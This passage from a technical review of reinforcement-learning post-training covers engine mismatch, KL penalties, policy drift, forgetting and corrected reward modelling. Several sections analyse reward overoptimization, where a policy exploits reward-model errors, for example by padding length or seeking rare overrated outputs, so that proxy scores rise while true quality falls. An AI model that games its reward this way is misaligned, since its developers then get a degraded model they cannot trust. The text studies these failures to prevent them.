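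The model that samples is a distorted copy of the model in training. Each update pulls the model in training towards this copy, and copying the new weights back distorts them again. The pull would be harmless if the copy stayed fixed. Subtracting the average reward for the prompt, as GRPO does, weakens the pull but doesn't remove it, because the expected reward of a half-written response is usually already above or below that average.

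### Reweighting the samples

The standard correction is importance weighting, which multiplies each response's gradient by

$$w(y)=\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}$$

If the inference engine generates a response with probability 25% and the training engine would generate it with probability 20%, the response's contribution to the gradient is multiplied by 0.8. In expectation, this weighting gives the same gradient as on-policy sampling.

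Weighting each response by the product of its token ratios increases variance. If the log ratios vary independently across tokens with a standard deviation of 0.01, the weights for 10,000-token responses are so uneven that a batch carries as much information as an on-policy batch 37% of its size. With a standard deviation of 0.03, the equivalent on-policy batch is about 1/8,000 of the size.

Developers therefore limit the weights. Truncation replaces any weight w above a cap C with C, and masking discards the samples whose weights exceed C. Both reduce the variance but bring back some bias. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, found that tokens with weights above 1 produced 99.96% of the weights' variance for one trained model, which is a good reason to limit only large weights. However, a cap that is too low can hurt performance.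 One of their models averaged 31.0% on five mathematics benchmarks without any correction, 31.4% with a cap of 2, and 8.9% with a cap of 1.13.

Developers also have to choose between weighting tokens and weighting whole responses. Token weights stay closer to 1 and are less noisy, but they correct only for the choice of each token, not for the sampling engine having written the text before it. A single weight for the whole response corrects for both but has much higher variance.

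PPO's own probability ratio does not solve the problem, because in many systems the training engine computes both the new and the old probability, so the ratio contains no information about the inference engine. Marek and Ryabinin avoid ratios and instead subtract the average of s under μ from every token's gradient, which cancels the pull exactly. On a 30-billion-parameter model, this beat importance weighting when they ran the inference engine at very low numerical precision. When they reduced the precision only mildly, uncorrected training was stable for 800 steps and did as well as the corrected versions.

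### Precision, routing or step size

Researchers agree that the mismatch exists but disagree about why it leads to collapse. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, blame the number format. Most developers train in BF16, a 16-bit format that covers a wide range but has only 7 bits for precision, so the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. The older FP16 has a narrower range but 10 bits for precision, so the next number after 1 is about 1.001. Switching to FP16 made the mismatch over whole responses about 24 times smaller.

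To test the effect on training, Qi and colleagues selected 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model already solved between 20% and 80% of the time. A sound algorithm should get close to 100% on such a set. In BF16, GRPO peaked at 73% in one software framework and 84% in another, then collapsed. Truncated token weights raised the peaks to 82% and 88% but did not prevent collapse. Masking whole responses did prevent it, but learning was slow and accuracy reached 95%. In FP16, a plain policy gradient with importance weights reached 99%. When they kept BF16 for training and switched only the inference engine to 32-bit arithmetic, the run was stable, which suggests that the mismatch caused the collapses, rather than BF16 training as such. Generation took nearly three times as long in that setup.

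The diagnosis is different for mixture-of-experts models, in which a small router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. A tiny rounding difference can change which experts the router selects, and the two engines then perform quite different calculations. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, call this the primary source of instability in such models. They record which experts are selected in the inference engine and reuse those choices in training, and they report that this stabilised their runs.

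To measure how much routing contributes to the mismatch, Yu and colleagues compared the two engines' outputs for a mixture-of-experts model and for an ordinary, or dense, one. The engines' log-probabilities for a candidate token differed by more than 0.5 in 9.87% of cases for the mixture-of-experts model and 0.003% for the dense one. On average, the engines chose different experts in 3.69 of 24 layers. Even where they agreed on every expert for the current token, 4.5% of the differences exceeded 0.5, though earlier disagreements in the same response may explain some of these. Yu and colleagues conclude that routing greatly amplifies the mismatch but is not its only source. Consistent with that, *Relax* (2026), a report on a training system, found that reusing the expert choices cut the mismatch by about 38%. The reward followed the same path with and without reuse, but none of those runs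 collapsed, so they do not show whether reuse would prevent a collapse. Routing also cannot explain the collapses that Qi and colleagues saw in a dense model.

In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) treat the collapse as a failure of optimisation. Their dense 4-billion-parameter model collapsed at around step 300, as the mismatch and the gradient noise grew together. Cutting the learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ prevented the collapse. They argue that lowering the learning rate slows progress roughly in proportion, but reduces the damage from noise in proportion to the square of the rate. Near step 100, the model's responses had jumped from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000. They prove that the gradient error is at most a constant times the square of the response length, so tripling the length raises this limit ninefold. They therefore propose treating the jump in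 length as a warning and repeatedly halving the learning rate afterwards. Halving it every 125 or 204 steps kept the 4-billion-parameter model stable, but halving it every 250 steps only delayed the collapse.

Other studies of these remedies have produced conflicting results. Zhang and colleagues switched to FP16 and saw much the same collapse as in BF16. The only form of importance weighting that worked for Zhang's group was truncated token weights, which had failed for Qi and colleagues. The two groups used different models and problem sets, and it is unclear which difference matters. Yu and colleagues found almost no benefit from FP16 over three seeds on each of three mixture-of-experts models, but their runs had not collapsed even without correction.

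The advice on learning rates conflicts too. In *Defeating the trainer-generator precision mismatch in TRL*, Dirhoussi, Gallouédec and colleagues (2026) rewarded a small model for short responses, a task that any working algorithm should learn within a few steps. With 32-bit training and BF16 inference, the model learned nothing useful at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ but succeeded at 10⁻⁵. The PPO ratio here compared the training engine's probabilities with the inference engine's, so rounding alone could push it past the clipping limit. By the third step, clipping had removed 13.5% of tokens from the gradient, against 1.0% with matched precision, although the policy had barely changed. Raising the limit until clipping had no effect restored learning at 10⁻⁶, even though the mismatch remained.

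The opposite fixes make sense if the failures are different. In Dirhoussi and colleagues' work, training stalled because clipping blocked the signal, and larger steps overcame this. Zhang and colleagues saw training collapse, probably because errors built up over many updates, and smaller steps slowed the build-up. A developer who knows only that the engines disagree cannot tell whether to raise or lower the learning rate.

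### Runs with the mismatch removed

The clearest evidence that the mismatch causes collapses comes from VeXact, the inference engine built for the zero-mismatch study. It reproduces the training engine's probabilities bit for bit by using the same model code and fixing the order of additions. The researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model twice, using REINFORCE on mathematics problems and changing only the inference engine. The training reward reached 0.574 with vLLM and fell to 0.255 after step 280, whereas it rose to 0.753 with VeXact. Accuracy on a separate mathematics competition fell from 29% to 7% with vLLM and reached 53% with VeXact.

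Training a dense 1.7-billion-parameter model with GRPO gave a similar result across three seeds. With VeXact, the reward stayed at about 0.93. With vLLM and old probabilities from the training engine, the reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 in the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and then dropped almost to zero. The usual estimates of KL divergence between successive policies stayed nearly flat through the first decline, so a developer watching them would have had no warning. Taking the old probabilities from vLLM instead avoided the final collapse, but the reward still fell to about 0.4. The reward falls partly because an update can improve the training engine's version of the policy without improving the version that writes the responses. In a check on early updates, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the opposite direction to the sign of their advantage, compared with none with VeXact.

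These comparisons show that the mismatch was not only a symptom of a run that would have failed anyway. Both engines used the same learning rate, so it was not too high in itself, though lowering it might still have helped by making each update's error smaller. In the mixture-of-experts model, VeXact removed rounding and routing differences together, so that comparison cannot separate their effects. The dense model has no routing and still collapsed, so rounding differences alone can be enough to cause collapse.

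Exact agreement is not always necessary. Truncating token weights and rejecting responses with a large accumulated mismatch brought the vLLM runs close to VeXact's results. In *Reformulate LLM Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Training under Black-box Discrepancy*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) penalised disagreement between the engines. They found that penalising even tiny gaps slowed learning, and that penalising only gaps above a threshold worked better. Developers can now get exact agreement with open-source software, as vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* demonstrates on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, but fixing the order of operations slows generation.

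### Collapse without a reward model

None of these runs used a learned reward model, so removing the reward model does not remove this cause of collapse. Almost all scored mathematics answers automatically, and Dirhoussi and colleagues counted tokens. The runs support the premise that RL can fail to converge, but they also show that the failure can come from the implementation, because the same algorithms trained steadily once the implementation was fixed.

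The mismatch is also a weak explanation for the complaints of 2023. The VeXact experiments allowed responses of 8,000 to 20,000 tokens, while a typical chat answer or summary has a few hundred at most. If the probabilities differ by a consistent 0.1% per token, they differ by a factor of 1.2 over 200 tokens, which importance weighting can easily correct.

DPO on a fixed dataset avoids this problem because it has no inference engine in the training loop. The training engine computes the probabilities in the loss, and a poor update cannot affect the next batch of data. Supervised training, where updates don't affect later data either, tolerates text from an entirely different model. Training on fixed data can still be unstable, however. When Marek and Ryabinin trained a small model offline, training was stable if they rewarded only successes but unstable if they included negative rewards, because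 the log-probability of a penalised response can fall indefinitely. DPO also lowers the probability of rejected responses, though it uses a different loss.

Preference training on fresh samples brings back the inference engine, so a distorted copy of the policy again generates each new batch of data. DPO may tolerate this mismatch better than RL does, because its loss does not assume that responses come from the current policy and has no PPO ratio for rounding errors to push past a clipping limit. The experiments above did not test this, since they all used policy-gradient RL.

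## How far the policy drifts during RL and what the KL penalty does

The second premise in the argument for single-stage training is that RL makes the policy drift away from the reference model. Training is meant to cause some drift, so drift counts against RL only when it does harm. It can lower the true quality of the responses, make them more alike, or erase skills that the training did not involve, and any of these can happen without the others.

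The usual measure of drift is the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model, averaged over prompts:

$$D=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

KL divergence is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Suppose a policy gives only responses that together held a tenth of the reference model's probability, and keeps their relative proportions. Its KL divergence from the reference model is log 10, or about 2.3 nats. That figure is the same whether the policy kept the best tenth, which raises quality sharply, or an arbitrary tenth, which only reduces variety. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) likewise notes that the KL penalty limits how much the policy changes but not in which direction.

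Some papers report drift per response and others per token, and the figures look very different. A drift of 0.3 nats per token comes to 60 nats over a 200-token response.

### Estimating the penalty from samples

Training software uses responses just sampled from the policy to estimate the KL divergence. The simplest estimate, K1, is the log-ratio log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) of the sampled response. In the two-response example, where the better response goes from a probability of 0.2 to 0.65, K1 is 1.18 for the better response and −0.82 for the worse one. Weighted by the policy's probabilities, these average to the correct 0.47, but neither is close to it. Another estimate, K3, is u − 1 − log u, where u is the inverse ratio π_ref(y)/π(y). K3 is 0.49 for the better response and 0.45 for the worse one, and the weighted average is also 0.47.

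Training needs the gradient of the KL divergence, however, and an estimator that gives an accurate value can still give the wrong gradient. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows that subtracting β times K1 from the reward, as classic RLHF does, gives the right gradient on average, but adding K1 to the loss and differentiating it does not. When K1 is in the loss, the reference model's probability drops out of the gradient because it does not depend on the parameters being trained. The remaining term, the gradient of log π, averages to zero over the policy's own samples, so the KL term adds noise without regularising the policy.

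GRPO differentiates the K3 estimator in the loss, which gives a biased gradient. For a single token, the correct penalty pushes the log-probability down with a weight of log(π/π_ref), while GRPO uses 1 − π_ref/π. The two weights are close when the policy is close to the reference model. Once a token has become ten times as likely as under the reference model, the correct weight is 2.3 and GRPO's is 0.9, and GRPO's always stays below 1. For a token that has become a tenth as likely, the weights are −2.3 and −9. GRPO's penalty is therefore comparatively weak when tokens become much more likely and strong when they become much less likely, so the same β penalizes drift differently in PPO and GRPO.

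PPO's clipping works only within each batch, so it limits how fast the policy drifts but not how far. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that without a KL penalty, the KL divergence from the initial policy grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. The square root of the divergence therefore grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. At that rate, a hundred updates in the same direction, each moving the policy 0.001 nats from the previous version, would leave it about 10 nats from where it started.

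### Collapse onto a single response

Without the KL penalty, the objective is the expected reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the policy that maximises it always gives the highest-scoring response, because any probability on a lower-scoring response reduces the average. Even with better exploration or a perfect reward, a user who asked ten times for a story idea would get the same top-scoring idea each time.

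With the penalty, the optimum is the reweighted reference model π\* from section 1, and β determines how much variety remains. A reward gap of Δ between two responses multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by e^{Δ/β}. For a gap of 0.5, the factor is 2.7 if β is 0.5 and about 22,000 if β is 0.05. A weak penalty can therefore lead to near-collapse even when the optimiser works perfectly. If the two responses have equal rewards, their ratio stays the same as in the reference model for any β.

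When a program checks answers and awards 1 or 0, all correct answers earn the same reward. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves that, under idealised conditions, policy-gradient training on such a reward finds the always-correct policy closest to the starting model, even without a KL penalty. If the policy can represent any distribution, this is the starting model with its wrong answers removed. Its drift is −log p, where p is the starting success rate, so a model that starts at 20% must drift at least 1.6 nats to reach 100%.

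The proof assumes that each round of training fits the policy's correct responses exactly, but an ordinary gradient step does not. For example, if a policy with one adjustable score per response assigns probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1 to two correct responses and 0.6 to a wrong one, the expected gradient raises the correct responses' scores in proportion to 0.18 and 0.06. The more common correct response therefore becomes more likely relative to the rarer one, even though both earn the same reward.

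Real RL runs lose rare solutions. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) tracked how many problems a model could solve at least once in up to 128 attempts. Training again on earlier successful responses kept more of these problems solvable than standard GRPO did.

Studies of human-feedback training report similar effects. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) found that RLHF made responses much less varied than SFT did, although the RLHF models handled unfamiliar prompts better. RLHF models may also lose calibration, according to the survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), so that their probabilities no longer match how often they are right. Poor calibration can matter even when a question has one good answer and less variety does no harm, because developers use those probabilities to judge when to trust a model.

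### When more drift lowers quality

Gao and colleagues measured how true quality changes as the policy drifts. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, which they used to train smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against the smaller models using PPO, mostly without a KL penalty.

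The gold reward first rose and then fell, while the smaller reward model's score kept rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward closely followed

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\gamma\log d)$$

where α and γ depend on the reward model. (The paper writes β for γ, which here would clash with the penalty coefficient.) The derivative is α − γ − γ log d. Setting it to zero gives the peak:

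$$d^*=e^{\alpha/\gamma-1},\qquad \mathrm{KL}^*=e^{2(\alpha/\gamma-1)},\qquad R(d^*)=\gamma\,d^*$$

The gold reward returns to its starting value of zero when log d = α/γ. The KL divergence at that point is e² (about 7.4) times its value when the gold reward peaks.

In the experiments, α was almost the same for reward models of every size, and γ was smaller for larger ones. The table uses invented coefficients, with α = 1 and two values of γ, to show how a smaller γ affects the gold reward.

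| KL divergence (nats) | Smaller reward model (γ = 0.5) | Larger reward model (γ = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.34 | 1.52 |
| 20 | 1.12 | 1.79 |
| 50 | 0.16 | 1.54 |
| 150 | −3.09 | −0.03 |

Policy quality peaks at 7.4 nats of drift with the smaller reward model and at 20 nats with the larger one, so whether a given amount of drift is safe depends on the reward model. With the larger model, a policy at 50 nats is about as good as one at 5.

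Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty raised the score from the smaller reward model at any given distance from the starting policy, but did not improve the gold reward at that distance. The penalty made the run settle at a smaller distance, much as stopping early would have done. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. If it holds more widely, the KL penalty is a way to choose how far the policy drifts, and developers who can measure true quality could choose that distance by stopping the run instead.

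They also compared RL with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Its drift is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. RL needed far more drift than best-of-n for the same gain in gold reward. KL divergence alone can therefore be a misleading way to compare training methods, including RL and DPO.

Later work extended the law in two directions. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same formula to DPO-type training, which a later section covers. Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of preference data, and Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supplied one. They treat the true rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.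 A policy that drifts K nats can then gain at most σ√(2K). If it learns from M comparisons, it also cannot do better than pick the best of the 2M or fewer responses they contain. Together these give

$$\text{gain}\ \le\ \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where p is the share of all responses that could answer a given prompt. With p = 1, 600 comparisons support about 7 nats of useful drift and 300,000 support about 13. Five hundred times as much data raises the limit on the gain by only 37%, and drift beyond the limit risks fitting the reward model's errors.

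Aouad and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter gold model label M pairs, varying M from 600 to 300,000. A linear function of √(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the best achievable gold reward, and about 95% to 96% when the labels were noisy. For the smallest reward model, log M fitted about as well as √(log M). They selected or reweighted samples from a fixed model and did not train a policy with RL, so the best stopping point for PPO, in nats, could be very different.

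### Reward errors that defeat the penalty

The KL penalty helps only if a policy has to drift far to exploit the reward model's errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, describe a case where a policy can exploit those errors without drifting far. The case depends on a heavy-tailed reward, meaning that the probability of a score above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

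Suppose the reference model's responses get a reward above any large t with probability 1/t². One in a trillion then gets a reward above a million. A policy that gives such responses one time in 100,000, and otherwise behaves like the reference model, gains at least 10 in average reward. Its KL divergence from the reference model is about 0.00015 nats. If the reference model's rewards were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a gain of 10 would require at least 50 nats.

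If the extreme scores are errors, this policy earns a huge reward for responses that are almost always the same as before and occasionally meaningless. Raising β does not help much, because there is almost no divergence to penalise. Kwa and colleagues proved that for any heavy-tailed reward distribution there are policies with arbitrarily high reward and arbitrarily little drift. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality itself has no upper limit, then the true quality of the optimal policy increases without limit as the penalty weakens.

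Tests of two open reward models found little sign of heavy tails. One of them, Starling 7B, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model. The tests also included a direct search for high-scoring token sequences. If a policy produced the best one 1% of the time, its KL divergence would rise by more than 13 nats and its average reward by about 0.02. RL would also be very unlikely to sample a one-in-a-trillion response, and a bounded reward cannot have heavy tails. Heavy tails are therefore a gap in the theory of the KL penalty, but they are unlikely to explain what developers saw in 2023.

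Gao and colleagues attribute the decline they measured in true quality mainly to reward models becoming less accurate on text unlike their training data, which the next section covers. Independent, light-tailed errors can't explain the decline, because they would let true quality keep rising.

### Forgetting other skills

*RL's Razor* tested whether RL erases old skills. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, with either SFT or GRPO. GRPO used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings to compare the methods at equal performance on the new task, and measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks. As performance on the new task improved, scores on these benchmarks barely changed with RL but fell with SFT, most sharply after training on mathematics.

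The further a model drifted on the new task, the more it forgot, whichever method had trained it. A curve based on the forward KL divergence, KL(π_ref‖π), explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small image-classification experiment. The RL penalty uses the reverse order, KL(π‖π_ref), which explained almost as much in the small experiment, at 93%. That experiment also made it possible to calculate which correct labels required the least drift. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL, so the outputs the model learned mattered more than the algorithm used to train it.

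On the science questions, they also tested whether drift and forgetting depended on the source of the data or on the use of wrong answers. Plain REINFORCE on the model's own correct answers caused about as little drift and forgetting as GRPO. SimPO, a single-stage preference loss, caused about as much as SFT when its correct and incorrect answers came from other models. This weakens the second premise as an argument for single-stage training, since the single-stage method caused more drift than RL in this experiment.

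In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern on other tasks. They trained each model on one task, using either GRPO or SFT on answers from a 70-billion-parameter model, and measured the gain on that task and the average loss on the others. Figures are in percentage points, and a negative loss is an improvement.

| Model and task | SFT gain | SFT loss elsewhere | GRPO gain | GRPO loss elsewhere |
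|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Chen and colleagues found that removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference to forgetting, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions. The source of the data mattered more. SFT on answers that the model wrote before training still caused severe forgetting, but generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data removed most or all of it. KL divergence also did not always predict forgetting in their experiments. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026)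 likewise describes KL divergence as an incomplete predictor, and reports that RL preserved more of a model's internal circuits than SFT.

RL does cause forgetting when the tasks are harder and follow one another. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model on five recent tasks in sequence. Its accuracy averaged 59.3% when tested on each task right after training on it, and 48.5% when tested on all five at the end. SFT did worse, falling from 62.8% to 40.3%. With a KL penalty, GRPO ended at 52.2%, but the penalty did not consistently help models of other sizes.

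Luo and colleagues attribute forgetting despite the KL penalty to the prompts on which the penalty is calculated. The penalty keeps the policy close to the old one on the current task, but forgetting happens on earlier tasks. A small KL divergence on the training prompts is good evidence that other skills are preserved only if those skills involve similar prompts. This may also be why KL divergence predicts forgetting well in some experiments and poorly in others.

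### A fixed reference, a moving one or none

Much recent training for reasoning has dropped the KL penalty. According to Luo and colleagues, the GRPO variants DAPO and GSPO removed it so that the model could learn more, and the ScaleRL recipe in section 2 also omits it. In *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a strong penalty (β = 0.1) lowered the accuracy of the GRPO-trained model by more than five points, while a weak one (β = 0.001) preserved it. The weak penalty had little visible benefit, however, since it did not make the trained model's partial solutions easier for the frozen reference model to continue.

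Dropping the penalty makes sense when a program can check the answers. The reward is bounded, the policy has no learned reward model to exploit, and on-policy data already limits forgetting. These reasons do not apply to a reward model trained on human comparisons, where Gao and colleagues found that the gold-standard reward eventually falls as optimization continues. Such training needs some limit on drift, though early stopping may work as well as a penalty.

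As a compromise, some developers periodically replace the reference model with the current policy and continue training. If each round reaches its optimum, the first produces a policy proportional to π_ref e^{r/β} and the second produces one proportional to π_ref e^{2r/β}, so k rounds have the same effect as a single round with β/k in place of β. In the two-response example with β = 0.5, the better response has a probability of 0.65 after one round and 0.93 after two.

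In theory, then, resetting the reference is just a slower way to weaken the penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested this and found that the reward model's scores behaved roughly as predicted, but the true reward was significantly higher with resets than in a single stage. The paper attributes this to resets changing the path the optimiser takes, which a calculation of the final optimum leaves out. Gao and colleagues' law also leaves out the path, because it predicts quality from how far the policy has moved.

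## Reward models scoring text unlike their training data

The third premise in the argument for single-stage training is that RL uses the reward model on responses unlike those in its training data. This is true by construction in classic RLHF, where the reward model learns from comparisons of the SFT model's responses and then stays fixed while RL changes the policy. The reward model therefore scores the kind of text it was trained on only at the first update.

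A large enough mismatch can make a reward model much less accurate. Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, trained one on short arguments and used it to score long student essays. Its scores had a correlation of 0.52 with the essays' ratings, compared with 0.86 for a reward model trained on essays. Smaller shifts reduce accuracy less. On legal questions from Reddit, a reward model trained on text rewritten in a formal style picked the preferred answer 71% of the time, compared with 77% for one trained on ordinary posts.

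A policy in training usually stays within one task, so its responses change less than that. But RL shifts the policy towards high-scoring responses, including those the reward model overrates, so a given error rate can do more harm in RL than in a test on randomly chosen text.

### Why unlimited data may not be enough

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) argue in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that training the reward model on more comparisons can fail as a remedy, even with unlimited data.

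Suppose the true quality of a response of L tokens is L − L²/400. Quality peaks at 100 at a length of 200 tokens, then falls as padding outweighs content. The SFT model's response lengths are spread evenly between 50 and 150 tokens. The reward model can represent reward only as a straight-line function of length. To keep the arithmetic simple, it learns from quality scores by least squares instead of from comparisons.

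The best-fitting line has the same slope as the curve at the centre of the data, 100 tokens, which is 1 − 100/200 = 0.5. It fits the data well, with errors of at most about 4 points while quality varies by 50. RL then makes the responses longer, because longer responses score higher. At 300 tokens the score is 100 points higher than at 100 tokens, but true quality is 75 at both lengths. Refitting the line to responses around 300 tokens gives a slope of −0.5.

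A million more scores for responses of 50 to 150 tokens would leave the original slope at 0.5. Comparing pairs of these responses would not reveal the problem either, because the longer of two responses is better whenever their average length is below 200 tokens. An annotator who always picks the better response would therefore always pick the longer one.

The general argument has the same form. Let φ stand for the reward model's parameters, and let ℒ_ref(φ) and ℒ_π(φ) be its average loss on pairs of responses written by the SFT model and by the current policy. Ordinary reward modelling with unlimited data finds φ_old, which minimises ℒ_ref. RL needs φ_new, which minimises ℒ_π, because the current policy writes the responses that the reward model has to score. By the definition of a minimum,

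$$\mathcal{L}_{\pi}(\phi_{\text{old}})\ \ge\ \mathcal{L}_{\pi}(\phi_{\text{new}})$$

The two sides are equal at the first update, when the policy is still the SFT model. After that the left side is generally larger, and more data from the SFT model cannot remove the difference, because φ_old is already defined for an unlimited amount. This error carries over into the policy gradient, so RL can converge perfectly, in the sense of section 2, and still end at a worse policy than it would have reached with φ_new.

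This argument depends on misspecification, meaning that no setting of φ reproduces human judgement exactly. If some setting did, it would minimise the loss on both kinds of text, and training on enough old data would find it. A reward model that could represent parabolas would recover the true curve from responses of 50 to 150 tokens and score a 300-token response correctly.

Even a correctly specified model can be badly wrong on new text when trained on finite data, but this error shrinks with more data. Suppose the parabola model learns from 100 scores, each with a random error of about 10 points. The standard error of its prediction is about 1.5 points at 100 tokens and 53 points at 300. With 10,000 scores, the standard errors fall to 0.15 and 5.3 points. The straight line overrates a 300-token response by about 98 points however many scores it learns from.

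Ackermann and colleagues assume reward models are misspecified but do not measure by how much. Real reward models with billions of parameters are far more flexible than a straight line, so a shortage of data could matter more for them than misspecification. Gao and colleagues' finding that larger reward models tolerate more drift fits either explanation, because a larger model can represent more and may also generalise better from the same data.

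### Reweighting the old comparisons

Ackermann and colleagues propose refitting the reward model to the comparisons it already has, with more weight on those that resemble the current policy's output. The method is importance weighting, which section 3 described for correcting differences between software engines. Each pair gets the weight

$$w=\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)\,\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

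If both responses in a pair have become twice as likely since RL began, the pair gets four times the weight. The probabilities of drawing the prompt and of the annotator preferring y_w cancel because they do not depend on the policy. The method requires no new responses or labels, but it does require each response's probability under the SFT model.

Reweighting also requires the old data to include responses like those the policy now writes. A language model gives every possible response some probability, so the weights are always defined, but a finite dataset may contain no such responses. In the length example, putting nearly all the weight on responses close to 150 tokens would lower the slope from 0.5 to about 0.25, but no weighting could make it negative, because quality rises with length throughout the data.

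Large weights also make the fit noisy. Ackermann and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the weighted fit's loss on the current policy's responses exceeds the best possible by at most

$$W\left(4\,\mathfrak{R}_N+C\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{N}\ln\tfrac{2}{\delta}}\right)$$

W is the largest weight, N is the number of comparisons, and C is the largest possible loss on one pair. The term ℜ_N measures how flexible the reward model is and usually shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. If W doubles, it therefore takes about four times as many comparisons to compensate. For real text, W can be extremely large because each weight multiplies token ratios across two whole responses.

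In their language-model experiments, Ackermann and colleagues therefore flatten the weights heavily. They cap the ratio at 10 and raise it to the power 0.001, so no weight exceeds about 1.002, and a pair that has become 10⁴³ times less likely still has a weight of about 0.9. This limits the noise, but the refitted reward model stays close to an unweighted one, and the loss is no longer guaranteed to approach its minimum.

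The theory also requires a new reward model after every policy update, which would take too much compute. Instead, training runs in stages of 100,000 responses. At the end of each stage the software computes the weights and refits the reward model. It then resets the value model and makes the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty. Refitting more often gave worse results, possibly because the value model is inaccurate for a while after each reset.

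### What the corrected reward model achieved

An 8-billion-parameter gold reward model, used in place of human annotators, labeled about 278,000 pairs and evaluated the results. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which it preferred a model's output to a reference response.

| Task and model | SFT | DPO | Ordinary RL | Corrected RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation, Pythia 1B | 17.8 | 43.7 | 62.9 | 73.6 |
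| Summarisation, Qwen 1.5B | 31.6 | 76.1 | 80.5 | 89.6 |
| Summarisation, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1 | 64.8 | 47.3 | 75.4 |
| Summarisation, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5 | 70.3 | 64.9 | 79.8 |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.5 | 12.4 | 21.3 | 24.5 |
| Chat, Qwen 1.5B | 39.3 | 67.6 | 66.1 | 69.5 |

The first row is an average over three seeds, with standard deviations of 0.7 points for DPO, 2.7 for PPO and 1.7 for corrected RL. The other rows are single runs. The RL algorithm was PPO, except on the 6.9-billion-parameter model, which was trained with GRPO.

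DPO beat ordinary RL in three of the table's six rows and lost in the other three. PPO's 47.3% with the 2.8-billion-parameter model is odd, since the same recipe reached 62.9% with a model about a third of the size. The low score may reflect a poor choice of β, because Ackermann and colleagues tried four values for DPO but kept a default value for PPO, and later found that a lower one worked better on the smallest model. With the 6.9-billion-parameter model, RL optimised against a reward model of only 1 billion parameters, whereas DPO fitted the preferences with the full-sized policy.

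On summarisation, DPO got worse when training continued beyond 100,000 pairs, so the table reports the shorter runs. It still did better than RL when the preference dataset was small.

Corrected RL came first in every row, and the result did not depend on the gold reward model. When GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, provided the labels and judgements, corrected RL had a 70.4% win rate on summarisation, compared with 57.0% for PPO. The extra reward modelling lengthened a training run from 549 to 653 minutes.

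It is less clear that a better reward model caused the gain. The method also changes the KL reference, and Ackermann and colleagues tested that change separately in single runs with the smallest model. Ordinary PPO scored 59.6%. Resetting the value model and the optimiser brought it to 60.0%, and moving the KL reference while keeping the original reward model brought it to 67.5%. The full method reached 71.7%. Moving the reference therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the improvement, with no correction to the reward model at all. (Weakening β in ordinary PPO helped too, but not as much as the full method.)

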